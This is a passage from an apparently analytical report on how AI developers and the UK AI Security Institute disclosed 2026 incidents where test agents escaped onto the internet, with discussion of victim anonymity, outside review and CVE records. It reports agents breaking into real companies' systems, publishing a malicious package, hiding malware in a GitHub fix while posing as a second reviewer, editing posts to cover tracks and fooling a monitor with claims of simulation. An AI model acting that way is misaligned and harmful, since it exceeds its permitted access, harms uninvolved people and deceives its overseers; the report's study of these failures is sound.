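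METR answers that harsh treatment would also do harm, because if the first company to let outsiders investigate a serious incident comes off worse than companies that keep their records closed, others will keep theirs closed too. The reviewers called the exercise an excellent precedent and thought it very valuable to bring outsiders in while OpenAI was still investigating. The risk of discouraging other companies is a good reason to accept a narrow review when the alternative is no review, but a poor reason to let the company choose the scope. The argument is much weaker where the law requires access, because the company can no longer respond to criticism by refusing the next investigation.

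OpenAI could easily have relaxed some of the limits, even in a voluntary review. It could have let the reviewers propose the dates to be covered, or at least list any similar events they had heard of outside those dates. Neither change would have required OpenAI to publish trade secrets.

### METR's proposal for investigating causes

METR had published a more ambitious plan the day before it agreed terms with OpenAI. According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to record incidents of agent misbehaviour systematically and to investigate the most serious ones in depth. Independent researchers would lead these investigations or review them closely. Investigators would first establish what the agents did, under what conditions and with what safeguards, including whether the agents deceived people or might have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause, for example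 by checking whether particular training runs had rewarded the behaviour and whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, so it suggests narrower early investigations to give the public basic facts. The Hugging Face review was roughly this kind of investigation. The reviewers got some of the access METR wants, but not the access to training data.

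| Access METR asks for | What the reviewers had at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved and reproduce the behaviour | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the main model |
| Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct events | About 1,300 transcripts, most missing a little activity |
| Interviews with staff | Conversations with nine researchers |
| Searches of the training data for similar incidents | None; training was out of scope |
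| For the most thorough investigations, experiments that remove parts of the training data to see what effect they had | None; training was out of scope |

Most of this would help a developer build a safer model more than it would help a victim. An investigator could learn why the conference organiser's agent deleted hotel bookings and still not know how many it deleted, because the reservation service's database is not on METR's list. To cover damage to other people's systems, the list also needs at least evidence from the affected party, supplied with its consent.

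Common Dreams quoted two experts, Arnold and Llerena, who compared the intrusion to a plane crash, though a less severe one. They said that, as far as they knew, everyone who had examined it had OpenAI's consent. They want a federal body that can compel companies to provide documents and testimony and can work with outside experts such as METR. One model is the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air crashes and publishes its findings. An airline contributes technical knowledge, but it cannot edit the investigators' conclusions or choose which week of records they may read.

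The comparison has limits. People notice when a plane crashes, whereas the wiki episode became public because researchers went looking for it. A federal investigator would therefore need companies to report incidents. It would also have to choose which ones to investigate, since METR had documented 44 cases of agents acting against their users' intentions by May 2026. And it would hold private data about people who may not know that an agent had read it. But it could obtain both the organiser's transcript and the connector's log without either company's consent.

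## Anthropic: three affected organisations left unnamed

Anthropic, the operator in this case, found damage that the victims had missed. On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, it began searching the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests for agents that had reached the internet when they should not have. It found that its models had entered the systems of three organisations. Anthropic published an account on 30 July without naming the organisations, so readers could not ask them about it.

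### The search

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a practice machine and retrieve a hidden piece of text. An outside company, Irregular, had built these exercises. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but the models had access because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. Six had harmed outside organisations. Four of these runs attacked the same organisation, and the other two each affected a different one. The earliest incident dated from April. Anthropic had identified all three organisations by Friday 24 July, and it notified them and Irregular on Monday 27 July. By 30 July it had reached only two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything. The organisation attacked in April may therefore have gone about three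 months without knowing that it should check its records and change its passwords.

The count of three was too low. On 9 September, Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It had happened in January, in an exercise by the same partner. Anthropic had used an AI agent for the July search so that it could publish quickly, and the search had missed a set of transcripts from exercises that also had internet access. Staff found these in August while collecting transcripts for an outside review by METR, which had not yet begun.

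Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude, its own model, review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search found the same four incidents and no others "of similar or worse severity", so there may have been milder ones.

Finding four known incidents again is only a modest test of a search. A search with an independent one-half chance of catching each incident would catch all four about once in 16 attempts (0.5⁴), so a search that poor is unlikely to have passed. But with a three-quarters chance, it would catch all four almost once in three attempts (0.75⁴ ≈ 0.32), even though it misses a quarter of all incidents. Anthropic also knew about the four when it designed the search.

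AI reviewers can also be misled by an agent's reasoning. Anthropic tested one of its monitoring tools on the transcript of an agent that had published malicious software. The tool flagged only about 1% of the agent's actions because it accepted the agent's written reasoning that everything around it was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the tool flagged about half. A search for damage to outsiders should therefore include a review of the agent's actions without its reasoning.

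### What Anthropic revealed and withheld

In July, Anthropic withheld the organisations' names and domains, the name of the malicious software package, and every transcript. Its September account gave much more detail about the damage.

| Incident | Model | Damage described in July | Damage added in September | Still withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real company mistaken for a fictional one | Claude Opus 4.7, four runs | Agents took credentials and gained access to a database with several hundred rows of live data | An agent downloaded user records in bulk and deleted some | Company's name and domain; transcripts |
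| Malicious package on a public registry | Claude Mythos 5, one run | 15 outside systems ran the package; the agent used one security company's credentials to get further into its systems | The agent reached that company's live database; all 15 systems probably belonged to security companies | Companies' names; redacted parts of the transcript |
| Break-in at an unrelated company | Unnamed research model, one run | The agent scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The agent downloaded files and inserted a remote-control script | Names of the company and model; transcript |
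| Break-in after the practice target failed | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one run | None: Anthropic had not found the incident | The agent gained administrator access, took credentials, changed settings and read one person's information | Third party's name; transcript |

A reader in July would have thought the first company had suffered only a data leak. The September account shows that it also had records to restore. The company in the third incident had a remote-control script to find and remove. Anthropic may have told both companies this privately much earlier, but its public account in July made the damage look smaller than it was.

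On 10 September, Anthropic corrected two details of the new account. It had written that the package stayed online for about 90 minutes and that the research model penetrated several neighbouring systems. In fact, the package was online for less than an hour, and the model tried several systems but entered only one. Anthropic gave the old and new versions of both statements.

### What an outsider can check

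The package incident is the easiest for the public to check because it left traces on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. *Edition 14*, a journalist's newsletter (Hakan, 2026), explains how to find them. PyPI's change log shows that a user created a package called mlflow-ui on 18 July and that it was quarantined within 18 minutes of publication. Download statistics show 19 downloads that day through pip, the standard installer. This fits Anthropic's count of 15 systems, since one machine can download a package more than once.

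Heute's *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026) reported that an outside security expert in Vienna had also spotted the malicious package and warned about it. Anthropic had credited PyPI's automatic security systems with removing it. Both accounts could be right if those systems acted on a warning.

These traces show an account name and a time. They support the claim that the event happened, but they can't show that an AI agent was using the account. OSV (2026), a public database of software flaws and malicious packages, attributes mlflow-ui to Anthropic's agent, but the copy of the record in OffSeq's *mlflow-ui (PyPI) · Malicious Code* lists Anthropic's assessment and transcript among its references, so the attribution is probably not independent evidence. News reports and the AI Incident Database's entry on the package have the same limitation where they rely on Anthropic's account of the incident.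 The upload date is more useful because PyPI recorded it six days before Anthropic found the incident, so Anthropic could not have shaped that record to fit its story.

The public has only Anthropic's word that an agent entered the systems in the other incidents. Irregular worked with Anthropic on the July review and began its own investigation, but it shares responsibility for the mistake that let the agents out. As with OpenAI, the best reason to believe the basic admission is that it embarrasses the company making it.

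How much damage the agent did is harder to establish, even for a victim. At the first company, an agent found accounts that earlier intruders seemed to have created, and Anthropic suspected that those intruders were other AI agents. The company's database might show which records were missing but not which intruder had deleted them. The attack ended when the company's system stopped responding, and Anthropic's transcript alone may not show whether the agent caused that.

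Outsiders can verify even less about the repair. In July, Anthropic said it was working with the two organisations it had reached, and by 9 September it had notified all affected parties. Neither account includes a statement from a victim that its systems were secure or its data restored.

To prevent a recurrence, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out rules for outside companies that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. The tests should have no internet access by default, and the companies should verify this before each one. They should also tell the model which systems are off limits and monitor each run as it happens. The testing companies could confirm publicly that they follow these rules, which would give readers a source besides Anthropic.

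### The wrong package

Anthropic's July account included enough detail for outsiders to start guessing which package its agent had published. The security firm Aikido proposed one called anthropickit because its date and behaviour seemed to fit. Another security firm, Corgea, published a page about the same package but noted that Anthropic had not released the name.

The match was wrong. On 6 September, someone using the name Boyd proposed mlflow-ui in an online group that looks for traces of AI agents on the web. Boyd thought he had written his analysis about a month earlier. Hakan checked it against PyPI's records and reported on 17 September, after Anthropic released its transcript, that Boyd was right.

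A match on date and behaviour is weak evidence because many malicious packages look alike. Suppose people uploaded 200 malicious packages to a registry during the period in question, and ten of those packages stole credentials and disappeared within an hour. An investigator who picked one of the ten at random would have a one-in-ten chance of being right. If one in five of the wrong packages also had about the right number of downloads, checking the download count would leave the right package and roughly two others, which is much better but still not good enough to accuse anyone.

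Mistaking one package for another can leave people exposed. A company that had installed mlflow-ui might search its logs for anthropickit, find nothing and wrongly conclude that it was safe. A company that had installed anthropickit might think the package came from a stray AI test when a criminal actually had its passwords. The publisher of anthropickit could also escape attention, because investigators would think the AI test explained the package.

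Misidentifying the victim harms a company that had no part in the incident. If a second hotel reservation service had closed for maintenance on the Tuesday when the agent deleted 400 bookings, a reader might mistake it for the victim, and hotels might leave it even though it had lost nothing. The service could deny the story but would struggle to prove that no intrusion had occurred.

StepSecurity, which protects software supply chains, felt it had to issue such a denial the day after Anthropic's disclosure. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic Incident*, wrote that StepSecurity was not the security company in Anthropic's account and that Anthropic had confirmed this in writing. The denial protected StepSecurity but slightly weakened the real victim's anonymity. If Anthropic gives this confirmation to every uninvolved company that asks, a company that can't get it starts to look like the victim.

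Anthropic would have done better to publish the package's name in July. The package had been offline for 12 days, and Anthropic had already given PyPI's staff the indicators they needed. Publishing the name could have helped people identify the affected security company, especially if that company had published its own findings about the package. But it would have ended the speculation about anthropickit and let anyone who had installed the package search for it. Anthropic believed that all 15 systems belonged to security companies testing new packages for malware, but if it was wrong about even one, that system's owner needed the name.

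### The transcript

On 30 July, Anthropic promised to publish a lightly redacted transcript of the package incident within a week. It released the transcript on 9 September, nearly five weeks late. According to Hakan, it is 1,022 pages long. It covers almost 1,900 actions by the agent.

Anthropic released it with a new explanation of what the agent had done. In July, the company had said that the agent believed PyPI was part of the simulation, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what people intend). In September, Anthropic said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on what they wrote. It now thought the agent had interpreted the evidence in whatever way let it continue.

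To test this, Anthropic showed separate copies of the same model each result the agent had received, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. The copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the agent had clearly said so in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. The agent could therefore recognise the evidence but usually did not do so during its task. Anthropic relied heavily on AI models to classify the answers, so the exact percentages are less certain than the large difference between them.

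The public transcript lets other researchers run similar tests with their own models and challenge Anthropic's explanation. They can also search the unredacted parts for harmful actions that Anthropic didn't mention. But they can't see what the affected security company found in its own database.

Anthropic also chose which incident the public could examine in this way. In July, it said that the attack on the company mistaken for a fictional one had the most serious impact, but it has kept the transcripts of that attack private to protect the victim. This may be justified, since the transcripts contain details of the victim's systems and users, but it leaves readers with less evidence about this incident than about any of the others.

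### METR's unfinished review

Anthropic also promised an outside review. It was in discussions with METR on 30 July and still planning the review on 31 August. On 9 September, it announced that they had signed an agreement giving METR access to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who could share confidential information with METR. The agreement was for eight weeks initially, and they could extend it.

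On paper, these terms are better than OpenAI's, which limited its reviewers to dates OpenAI had chosen. METR could look for earlier incidents and ask whether the first search should have found the January one. But METR does not appear to have published any findings on the incidents by early December, about a month after an eight-week term starting on 9 September would have ended. The delay may just mean that the review is thorough. Until METR publishes its findings, the agreement is a reason to expect better evidence but does not corroborate Anthropic's account.

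Two other assessments of Anthropic that METR published that autumn show how much the terms of a review matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied solely on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication, but removed nothing. Anthropic did remove evidence from the November assessment of its research, and METR quoted the company's reason, which was to protect information that "could accelerate other AI developers". In its review of the incidents, METR should state which omissions protect Anthropic in this way and which protect the victims.

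### Should the victims stay unnamed?

The case for anonymity was strong on 30 July. The organisations had not agreed to take part in the tests, and Anthropic's agents had got in through basic weaknesses that other intruders could use. Anthropic had so far reached only two of the three. If it had named the third, attackers might have learned of the weakness before the organisation did. Even after fixing the weakness, a named organisation might lose customers over an incident that someone else had caused.

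The main objection is that an unnamed victim, like Organization 1 in OpenAI's report, cannot publicly contradict the operator without identifying itself. If the first company had noticed that Anthropic's July account did not mention the deleted records, it could have asked Anthropic for a correction. If Anthropic had refused, the company would have had to identify itself or stay silent. Nothing suggests that this happened or that any of the victims disputes Anthropic's account, but their silence is not evidence that they agree with it.

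Anthropic could have reduced this problem without naming anyone. Before publication, it could have shown each organisation the passage about its systems, then stated in the report whether the organisation accepted it, disputed it or had not replied. For the organisation it had not reached, Anthropic would have had to report no reply. Readers would still have had to trust Anthropic's summary of what the victims said.

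METR could do better by contacting the victims itself, with their consent. In the hotel case, a reviewer could compare the reservation service's records with the organiser's transcript and report that the victim confirms the loss of 400 bookings but disputes that all of them were restored. The public would learn of the disagreement but not the service's name. To keep the service anonymous, the reviewer would have to let it check the wording before publication. The organiser should have no power to remove the service's objection.

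## The UK AI Security Institute: paraphrased evidence and a project later named

Five days after Anthropic's first account, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests companies' most advanced models, disclosed that agents in one of its own tests had targeted real people. Like Anthropic, it named none of those affected, but it published paraphrases of much of what the agent had written to them, which Anthropic had not done. Sixteen days later, Reuters named the software project that the agent had attacked.

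### 122 runs and 19 actions

AISI's *Incident Report*, published on 4 August 2026, describes a hacking exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models on a simulated network. To measure the most the models could do, AISI gave them internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. Between 25 and 28 July, agents in 10 of the runs took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about 21%), and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. Most of the 19 actions came from one agent's sustained activity, so the number is not a count of victims.

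That agent searched the internet for terms from the exercise and found two developers who had nothing to do with it. Gooding explains in *UK Cyber Test* that the agent wrongly expected one of their open-source projects to give it a way into the simulated network. It proposed a bug fix with malicious code hidden inside on GitHub, where developers publish and review code. It also created a second account to pose as a user who had checked the fix and found it safe. A computer science student warned publicly that the code was malicious, and the project's maintainer rejected the fix.

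AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual traffic on the morning of 28 July, and staff stopped all the runs within an hour. By then the most serious run had finished, after 34 and a half hours, according to WorkOS's *An agent invented a reviewer to get its pull request merged* (2026). The student had given his warning during that run, so he caught the attack before AISI knew about it. The one-hour figure measures how quickly AISI responded to its own alert, not how long outsiders were exposed.

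AISI said it had found no evidence of real-world harm. But when the student tested the code in an isolated container, the agent briefly took control of the container, without escaping it or obtaining any credentials. Gooding reports that code from another run executed in at least 53 containers on GitHub's own machines. AISI could not tell whether the developers had opened files the agent sent them. The lack of evidence of harm is reassuring, but it is partly because AISI could see only its own side of these events.

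### Rewording the comments

In its technical report, AISI replaced people and accounts with labels such as "PERSON_C". It also rewrote the public comments, keeping the subject, length and tone of the originals. Discussions on GitHub are public, so anyone could have searched for an exact sentence and found the thread and the names of everyone in it. The rewording prevents this, but readers can still see how the agent tried to persuade people.

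Reuters later quoted part of the student's original warning, in which he wrote that the proposed change "contains a hidden malware dropper" (a program that installs other malicious software). In AISI's version, which Willison (2026) transcribed, the change "contains malware!" If these are the same comment, AISI kept the meaning but removed the technical term that would have been most useful in a search.

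The drawback of paraphrasing is that readers have to trust the operator's account of its own agent's lies. In AISI's version, the agent claims that nothing in its code "downloads or executes anything". Whether that was a flat lie or a narrower claim that was technically true depends on the agent's exact words. METR's paraphrases of OpenAI's transcripts had the same weakness, although those protected a company's secrets and AISI's protect bystanders. The student and the maintainer already knew what the originals said, so AISI could have asked them, without revealing anything, to confirm that the new wording was fair.

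Rewording also leaves other clues in place. AISI disclosed the dates, the platform and the kind of change the agent had proposed. The Decoder's *An AI agent went rogue during UK safety tests* repeated from the technical report that the agent had switched to Danish for a maintainer who spoke it. Suppose 2,000 other projects received a similar bug fix on those dates, and somebody warned of malware in one case in 100, which leaves 20 projects. If one maintainer in 50 speaks Danish, the expected number of wrong matches falls to 0.4, so the right project might well be the only one left. AISI could have written "in the maintainer's own language", which would have described the same behaviour and revealed much less.

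### GitHub as a witness

AISI told GitHub about the agents' activity before publishing. GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. The two organisations removed material the agents had left behind and notified the users the agents had interacted with.

GitHub's evidence matters because the agent edited its earlier posts and rewrote the history of its code after the student exposed it. Anyone who opened the page afterwards would have seen a version that made the agent look more innocent. AISI's transcripts should show what the agent originally posted, and GitHub's own records are the obvious way to check those transcripts.

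| Question | AISI | Student and maintainer | GitHub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did one agent control both accounts? | Yes, from the transcript | They saw two apparent people | Sign-up and connection records could link the accounts, but not show that an AI used them |
| What did the posts say before the agent edited them? | What the agent sent, if the transcript is accurate | Whatever they remember or saved | Earlier versions, if GitHub kept them |
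| Did other people download the code? | Only if their machines contacted the agent | Only what they did themselves | Access records may show it |
| Did code get out of GitHub's containers? | Only what came back to the agent | No evidence | Logs from its own machines |
| Did the developers open the files sent to them? | Could not establish this | The developers know | No evidence, as the files went through another service |

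GitHub has published very little of this. Its confirmation that the activity broke its terms supports the claim that the event happened, but not AISI's count of 19 actions or its finding of no harm. GitHub also has a reputation to protect, since its sign-up checks let the fake accounts through and its machines ran the code.

GitHub suspended an account that agents had used in another run, and an agent appealed while posing as a human, so the suspension must have come before AISI stopped the runs and began investigating. The record of this suspension is especially useful because, like PyPI's upload date in the Anthropic case, it is evidence the operator could not have shaped to fit its own version of events.

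There were good reasons to remove the material quickly. Some of it contained hidden instructions meant for other people's coding agents, and later agents in AISI's test had found and reused accounts left by earlier ones. But once the originals are gone, outsiders cannot compare them with AISI's paraphrases or look for actions that AISI missed. Someone who read the thread without commenting may also never learn that two of its participants were the same AI.

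GitHub could avoid most of this loss by saving the posts, their earlier versions and the account records before removing anything. It could give a copy to an outside reviewer and leave a notice on the page saying that an AI agent had written the removed comments. The notice would have to be vague, because otherwise people could find the project by searching for the notice's wording.

### How Reuters made the link

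The Reuters story of 20 August, carried by Carrier Management (2026), named the project and the student, who had agreed to an interview. Reuters checked what he said against archived GitHub messages and emails from the time. GitHub told Reuters it had suspended the fake accounts Reuters had identified. AISI referred Reuters to its report and declined to comment further.

The student said that AISI had contacted him to explain that he had been arguing with an AI agent, which connects the thread directly to AISI's test. This is much stronger evidence than the match on date and behaviour that led outsiders to the wrong package in Anthropic's case. SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* then matched the labels in AISI's report to the people and accounts in the thread.

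Reuters did not say whether the student had approached its reporters or they had found the thread first, so the rewording may have worked as AISI intended. AISI had rightly told the student what had happened to him, and he was free to talk about it. Victims who are properly notified will always be able to identify the incident, and it would be wrong for an operator to demand their silence in return.

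Reuters could not reach the maintainer, however, so there is no evidence that he agreed to have his project named. SC Media later printed his username. He had rejected the malicious code, which reflects well on him, but the attention could still bring him unwanted contact or new attacks. Anonymity is hard to keep when several people share it, because one person's account can identify another. If a hotel guest told a newspaper about a booking that an agent had deleted, readers could soon work out which reservation service the hotel used. An operator can therefore promise an affected party only that it will not publish their name itself.

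AISI still used placeholders for the maintainer and his projects in a follow-up paper in October. This was sensible because, although the placeholders no longer hid much, dropping them would have officially confirmed a name that the maintainer had not publicly accepted.

### Credit for the person who raised the alarm

Companies had turned the student down for more than 20 internships that summer, and he was contributing to open-source projects to improve his CV. He recognised an attack by one of the most capable AI models in the world and didn't back down when two accounts insisted he was wrong. For 16 days, the official report of the incident included no name that he could show an employer.

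Besides leaving out his name, AISI gave him too little credit. In its summary, it said that a human maintainer had caught the malicious code. Further down, it mentioned that a member of the public had suspected the code and opened it in a safe environment, but not that he had warned the maintainer. AISI could have credited him properly without revealing anyone's identity by writing that a member of the public had identified the malware and warned the maintainer.

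Crediting the student by name was harder because readers could have used his public GitHub activity to find the project and its maintainer. AISI would have needed both men's agreement. If the maintainer had refused or not replied, AISI could have given the student a signed letter describing what he had done, to show to employers in confidence. He clearly did not mind being identified by the time he spoke to Reuters, but AISI could not have known that without asking him.

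### A government body reporting on itself

AISI has no model to sell, so it had less to lose commercially than OpenAI or Anthropic. But it had a reputation to protect, and it relies on AI companies for access to models with safeguards switched off. In its report, AISI frankly admitted that it had not reconsidered the risks of internet access quickly enough as models improved, and that it had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It had also given some agents faulty instructions. According to Gooding, those instructions ruled out the route the agents were supposed to take in the two most serious Mythos 5 runs.

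In the same report, AISI described itself as "a capable organisation with strong safety practices", which a company might have written about itself. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reported that AISI declined interview requests and that the government made none of its staff available.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The evaluations were never sealed* (2026) compared four organisations' disclosures from that summer and found that only AISI had discovered its own incident through routine monitoring. The others learned of theirs after someone else's disclosure. This counts in AISI's favour, although the alert came too late to stop the worst run.

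The larger difference from the company cases is that AISI ran the agents but had not developed the models. (An entry in OECD's *Student Uncovers Rogue AI Attempting GitHub Supply-Chain Attack* (2026) gets this wrong.) AISI had a reason to blame the model and Anthropic had a reason to blame the test, but both made admissions against their interests. AISI accepted that its choices had partly enabled the behaviour. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reported that Anthropic called its model's behaviour severe. Their agreement is more persuasive than a statement from a company that both built and ran the agent. But Anthropic studied the incident through AISI's transcripts, so the two still count as one source on the basic facts.

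AISI and Anthropic agreed that a few researchers at each organisation could read the full transcripts, while a larger group could read redacted versions. AISI's follow-up paper, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), drew on the full transcripts. During the incident, the agent had written that the people it was targeting were simulated. The researchers recreated the situation in a closed simulation and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was real and uninvolved. With all 16, the model still attacked every time, although when asked directly it usually said that attacking would harm a real person. Even with an added section telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 trials.

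Given these results, the agent's statements about simulated people are weak evidence that it made an honest mistake. An outsider would also want to judge how obvious it was that the developers were real. The best evidence would be their profiles, other projects and past activity, but AISI has to remove those details to protect the developers.

AISI also had to find out whether anything similar had happened before. By early August it had scanned about 40,000 older transcripts containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Those transcripts averaged about 100 messages each, while the 122 runs in the incident averaged about 1,745, for a total of 212,840. Agents in short runs have less time to go outside their task, so a clean result from the older transcripts would be weak evidence of how often agents misbehave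 in long ones.

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and announced on 1 October that it could resume most testing. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) lists monitoring during each run and tighter limits on internet access among the changes it made. The National Cyber Security Centre, another government body, supported the work. Its expertise makes the changes more credible, but it is not an outside check because it helped to make them.

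### The planned METR review

On 4 August, AISI said it intended to have METR review the incident and that the two organisations were still working out the scope. On 23 October, it said it was giving METR the transcripts and other access. METR does not appear to have published a review by early December, four months after the disclosure. Wijk and colleagues published their review four weeks after agreeing terms with OpenAI, but they had accepted a narrow set of questions.

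The wait may be worthwhile if METR is using it to look beyond the transcripts. With the student's and the maintainer's consent, METR could compare AISI's paraphrases with the original comments. It could also ask GitHub whether its records match the accounts, posts and times in the transcripts, and whether anyone else downloaded the code. GitHub could answer without publishing its users' data, and METR could report any discrepancy without naming anyone who still wanted to stay anonymous.

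## The CVE system: public numbers for flaws

Outsiders trying to identify the package that Anthropic's agent had uploaded picked the wrong one, because they had little more than a date and a description to go on. Security teams at a software maker, a hospital and a government agency can avoid such mix-ups about a software flaw by quoting its CVE number. Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) is a voluntary international programme that gives each publicly known flaw a number and publishes a short record of it.

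### How a flaw gets its number

The programme leaves most of the work to organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities, which assign numbers and publish records, each within an agreed scope. More than 500 had joined by May 2026, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Announce* (2026). Many are software makers that cover their own products. Others include researchers, national response teams and companies that pay rewards for finding bugs.

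The CVE Program's current *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) took effect on 25 August. They define a vulnerability as one or more weaknesses in a product that someone can exploit, with a harmful effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability. An attacker might read private data, change it or make it unavailable. A wider clause covers conditions or behaviours that allow a breach of security policy.

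The authority whose scope best fits the flaw, usually the product's maker, gets the first chance to assign a number. If the flaw is already public and the maker refuses or fails to reply within 72 hours, a supervising organisation called a Root must decide whether the flaw exists. If it does, the Root must have another authority assign a number within 72 hours of learning of the refusal. A maker therefore can't keep a public flaw out of the catalogue by ignoring it. In the CVE Program's *CVE CNA Workshop Meeting Notes 2024* (2024), someone says that if a company declines to write a record, somebody else will, and the company can then only dispute it.

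An authority first reserves a number without yet publishing a record. The finder and the maker can use the number privately while they work on a repair, and the programme lets them agree on how long to keep the flaw secret. Once the authority has made the number public, it must publish the record within 72 hours. It can later reject the number, for instance if two numbers turn out to describe the same flaw. A record stays published if someone disputes it, but the authority can tag it as "disputed" and must then explain the disagreement. Readers of Anthropic's reports had no such way to learn whether a victim disagreed.

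A record must identify at least one product that the flaw affects or might affect, give the flaw's type or cause, and describe the flaw in English. It must also link to at least one other public source, so the flaw cannot first become public through the record. Authorities should normally list the repaired versions too.

A CVE record is only a claim, but outsiders can often test it. Someone with the right skills can install the affected version on an isolated machine, reproduce the flaw, then install the repaired version and check whether the flaw is gone. This doesn't require a victim's data or anyone's consent. A patch from the maker is also good evidence that the flaw was real, because companies rarely issue one without a reason.

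### Flaws that customers cannot patch

The test is much harder when the maker runs the only copy of the product. Customers of a hosted service have nothing to install, and outsiders can't keep the old version to experiment on. After the repair, they have to rely on the maker and anyone who examined the flaw earlier.

Flaws in hosted services can get CVE numbers. Under the CVE Program's rules, a numbering authority must not decide whether to assign a number based solely on the type of technology, such as cloud services or artificial intelligence. Authorities should publish a record if a flaw could cause significant harm, or if someone other than the maker needs to act or assess the risk. If every known affected product exists only as a hosted service, the record must carry the tag "exclusively-hosted-service".

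In the hotel case, the connector's over-powerful token could qualify for a CVE number. Even after a repair, the connector's customers would want to know to search their logs. But this part of the rules is a recommendation, so the connector could decide not to publish. A researcher who found the flaw could then ask another authority to assign the number.

The CVE rules advise against assigning numbers to flaws in products that were never publicly available. This excludes most of what failed inside OpenAI in July, including the research prototype and the company's own test environment. The exceptions were flaws in software that other people also used, such as JFrog's Artifactory.

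### The record for CVE-2026-66384

According to OpenAI's August report, agents began using a previously unknown flaw in the company's copy of Artifactory on 9 July. JFrog reserved CVE-2026-66384 for it on 25 July and published the record on 12 August, 34 days after the first use.

Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-66384* (2026) reproduces the record. JFrog listed the affected versions as those before 7.146.35 and those from 7.161.0 up to but not including 7.161.16. It also gave the flaw a standard code for its type, rated its severity 5.3 out of 10, and credited Kostya Kortchinsky, an OpenAI employee, with finding it.

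The version numbers let customers check whether they are still exposed after an upgrade. JFrog had already published a record for another Artifactory flaw on 27 July (CVE Program, *Potential authentication bypass leading to privilege escalation in Artifactory*, 2026). In the newest line of versions, 7.161.15 fixed that flaw. A customer that upgraded to 7.161.15 in July would have been safe from the earlier flaw but still exposed to CVE-2026-66384, and could find this out by comparing the August record with the version on its server.

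JFrog also confirmed the flaws outside the CVE records. It wrote in *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) that it had protected its cloud customers itself and told customers running their own copies to upgrade. OpenAI reported that the two companies had reproduced the flaws and tested the patches together. JFrog had an interest in its software having no flaws, so its confirmation is stronger evidence than a second statement from OpenAI would be.

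On 27 August, the day after OpenAI published its report, the US cybersecurity agency CISA added CVE-2026-66384 to its catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have used. Paganini (2026) reported in *U.S. CISA adds ownCloud, Linux Kernel, and JFrog Artifactory flaws* that federal agencies had until 10 September to fix the flaw.

### What the record leaves out

Someone who read only the CVE record would not know that an AI agent had used the flaw.

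| Question | In the CVE record | Where the answer appeared |
|---|---|---|
| Which product and versions? | Artifactory, two ranges of versions | The record itself |
| Who found the flaw? | An OpenAI employee | JFrog credited OpenAI's models with finding the Artifactory flaws |
| Who used it? | No field | OpenAI: an agent running its internal research model |
| Against whom? | No field | OpenAI: its own test infrastructure |
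| With what damage? | No field; the score rates the flaw in general | OpenAI: a successful change to stored data, with no evidence that it affected other workloads |

JFrog could have recorded the finder slightly better, because authorities may credit tools as well as people in a separate field. But it had no proper place to describe the event. The rules allow only information that helps identify or describe the flaw in the description, which rules out an account of the victim's losses.

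CISA's data were inconsistent on whether anyone had exploited the flaw. SOCRadar's *CVE-2026-66384* lists the flaw as exploited, based on CISA's catalogue, but also gives CISA's separate assessment of exploitation as "None". CISA gave the other Artifactory flaw the same assessment about 45 minutes after JFrog published the record. Both assessments look like quick first judgements, and the one for CVE-2026-66384 evidently remained after better evidence appeared.

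Other publishers then supplied the missing details, sometimes incorrectly. Knox Systems' *CVE-2026-66384* describes the flaw as one that agents used to escape an isolated environment. OpenAI's report attributes the escape to other weaknesses in Artifactory and states that the use of CVE-2026-66384 played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. A company checking its own exposure to that attack could therefore have focused on the wrong flaw.

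Security agencies can add the missing context in their own advisories. In an advisory on the July flaws in Artifactory, the Dutch government's NCSC (2026) wrote that an OpenAI model had exploited them and attacked a third party. Its source was OpenAI's own announcement, so the advisory spread the account without corroborating it.

### Which agent failures qualify

An agent's use of an unknown flaw can lead to a CVE record, as it did with Artifactory, because the product has a defect that its maker can repair. Each CVE number identifies a defect, so 20 intrusions through the same defect would still produce one record. An intrusion through a flaw that already has a number produces no new record. On 19 July, for example, OpenAI's agents used CVE-2026-53362, a flaw in the Linux operating system that was already public. CISA added that flaw to its catalogue on the same day as the Artifactory one,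 but nobody needed to write a new CVE record.

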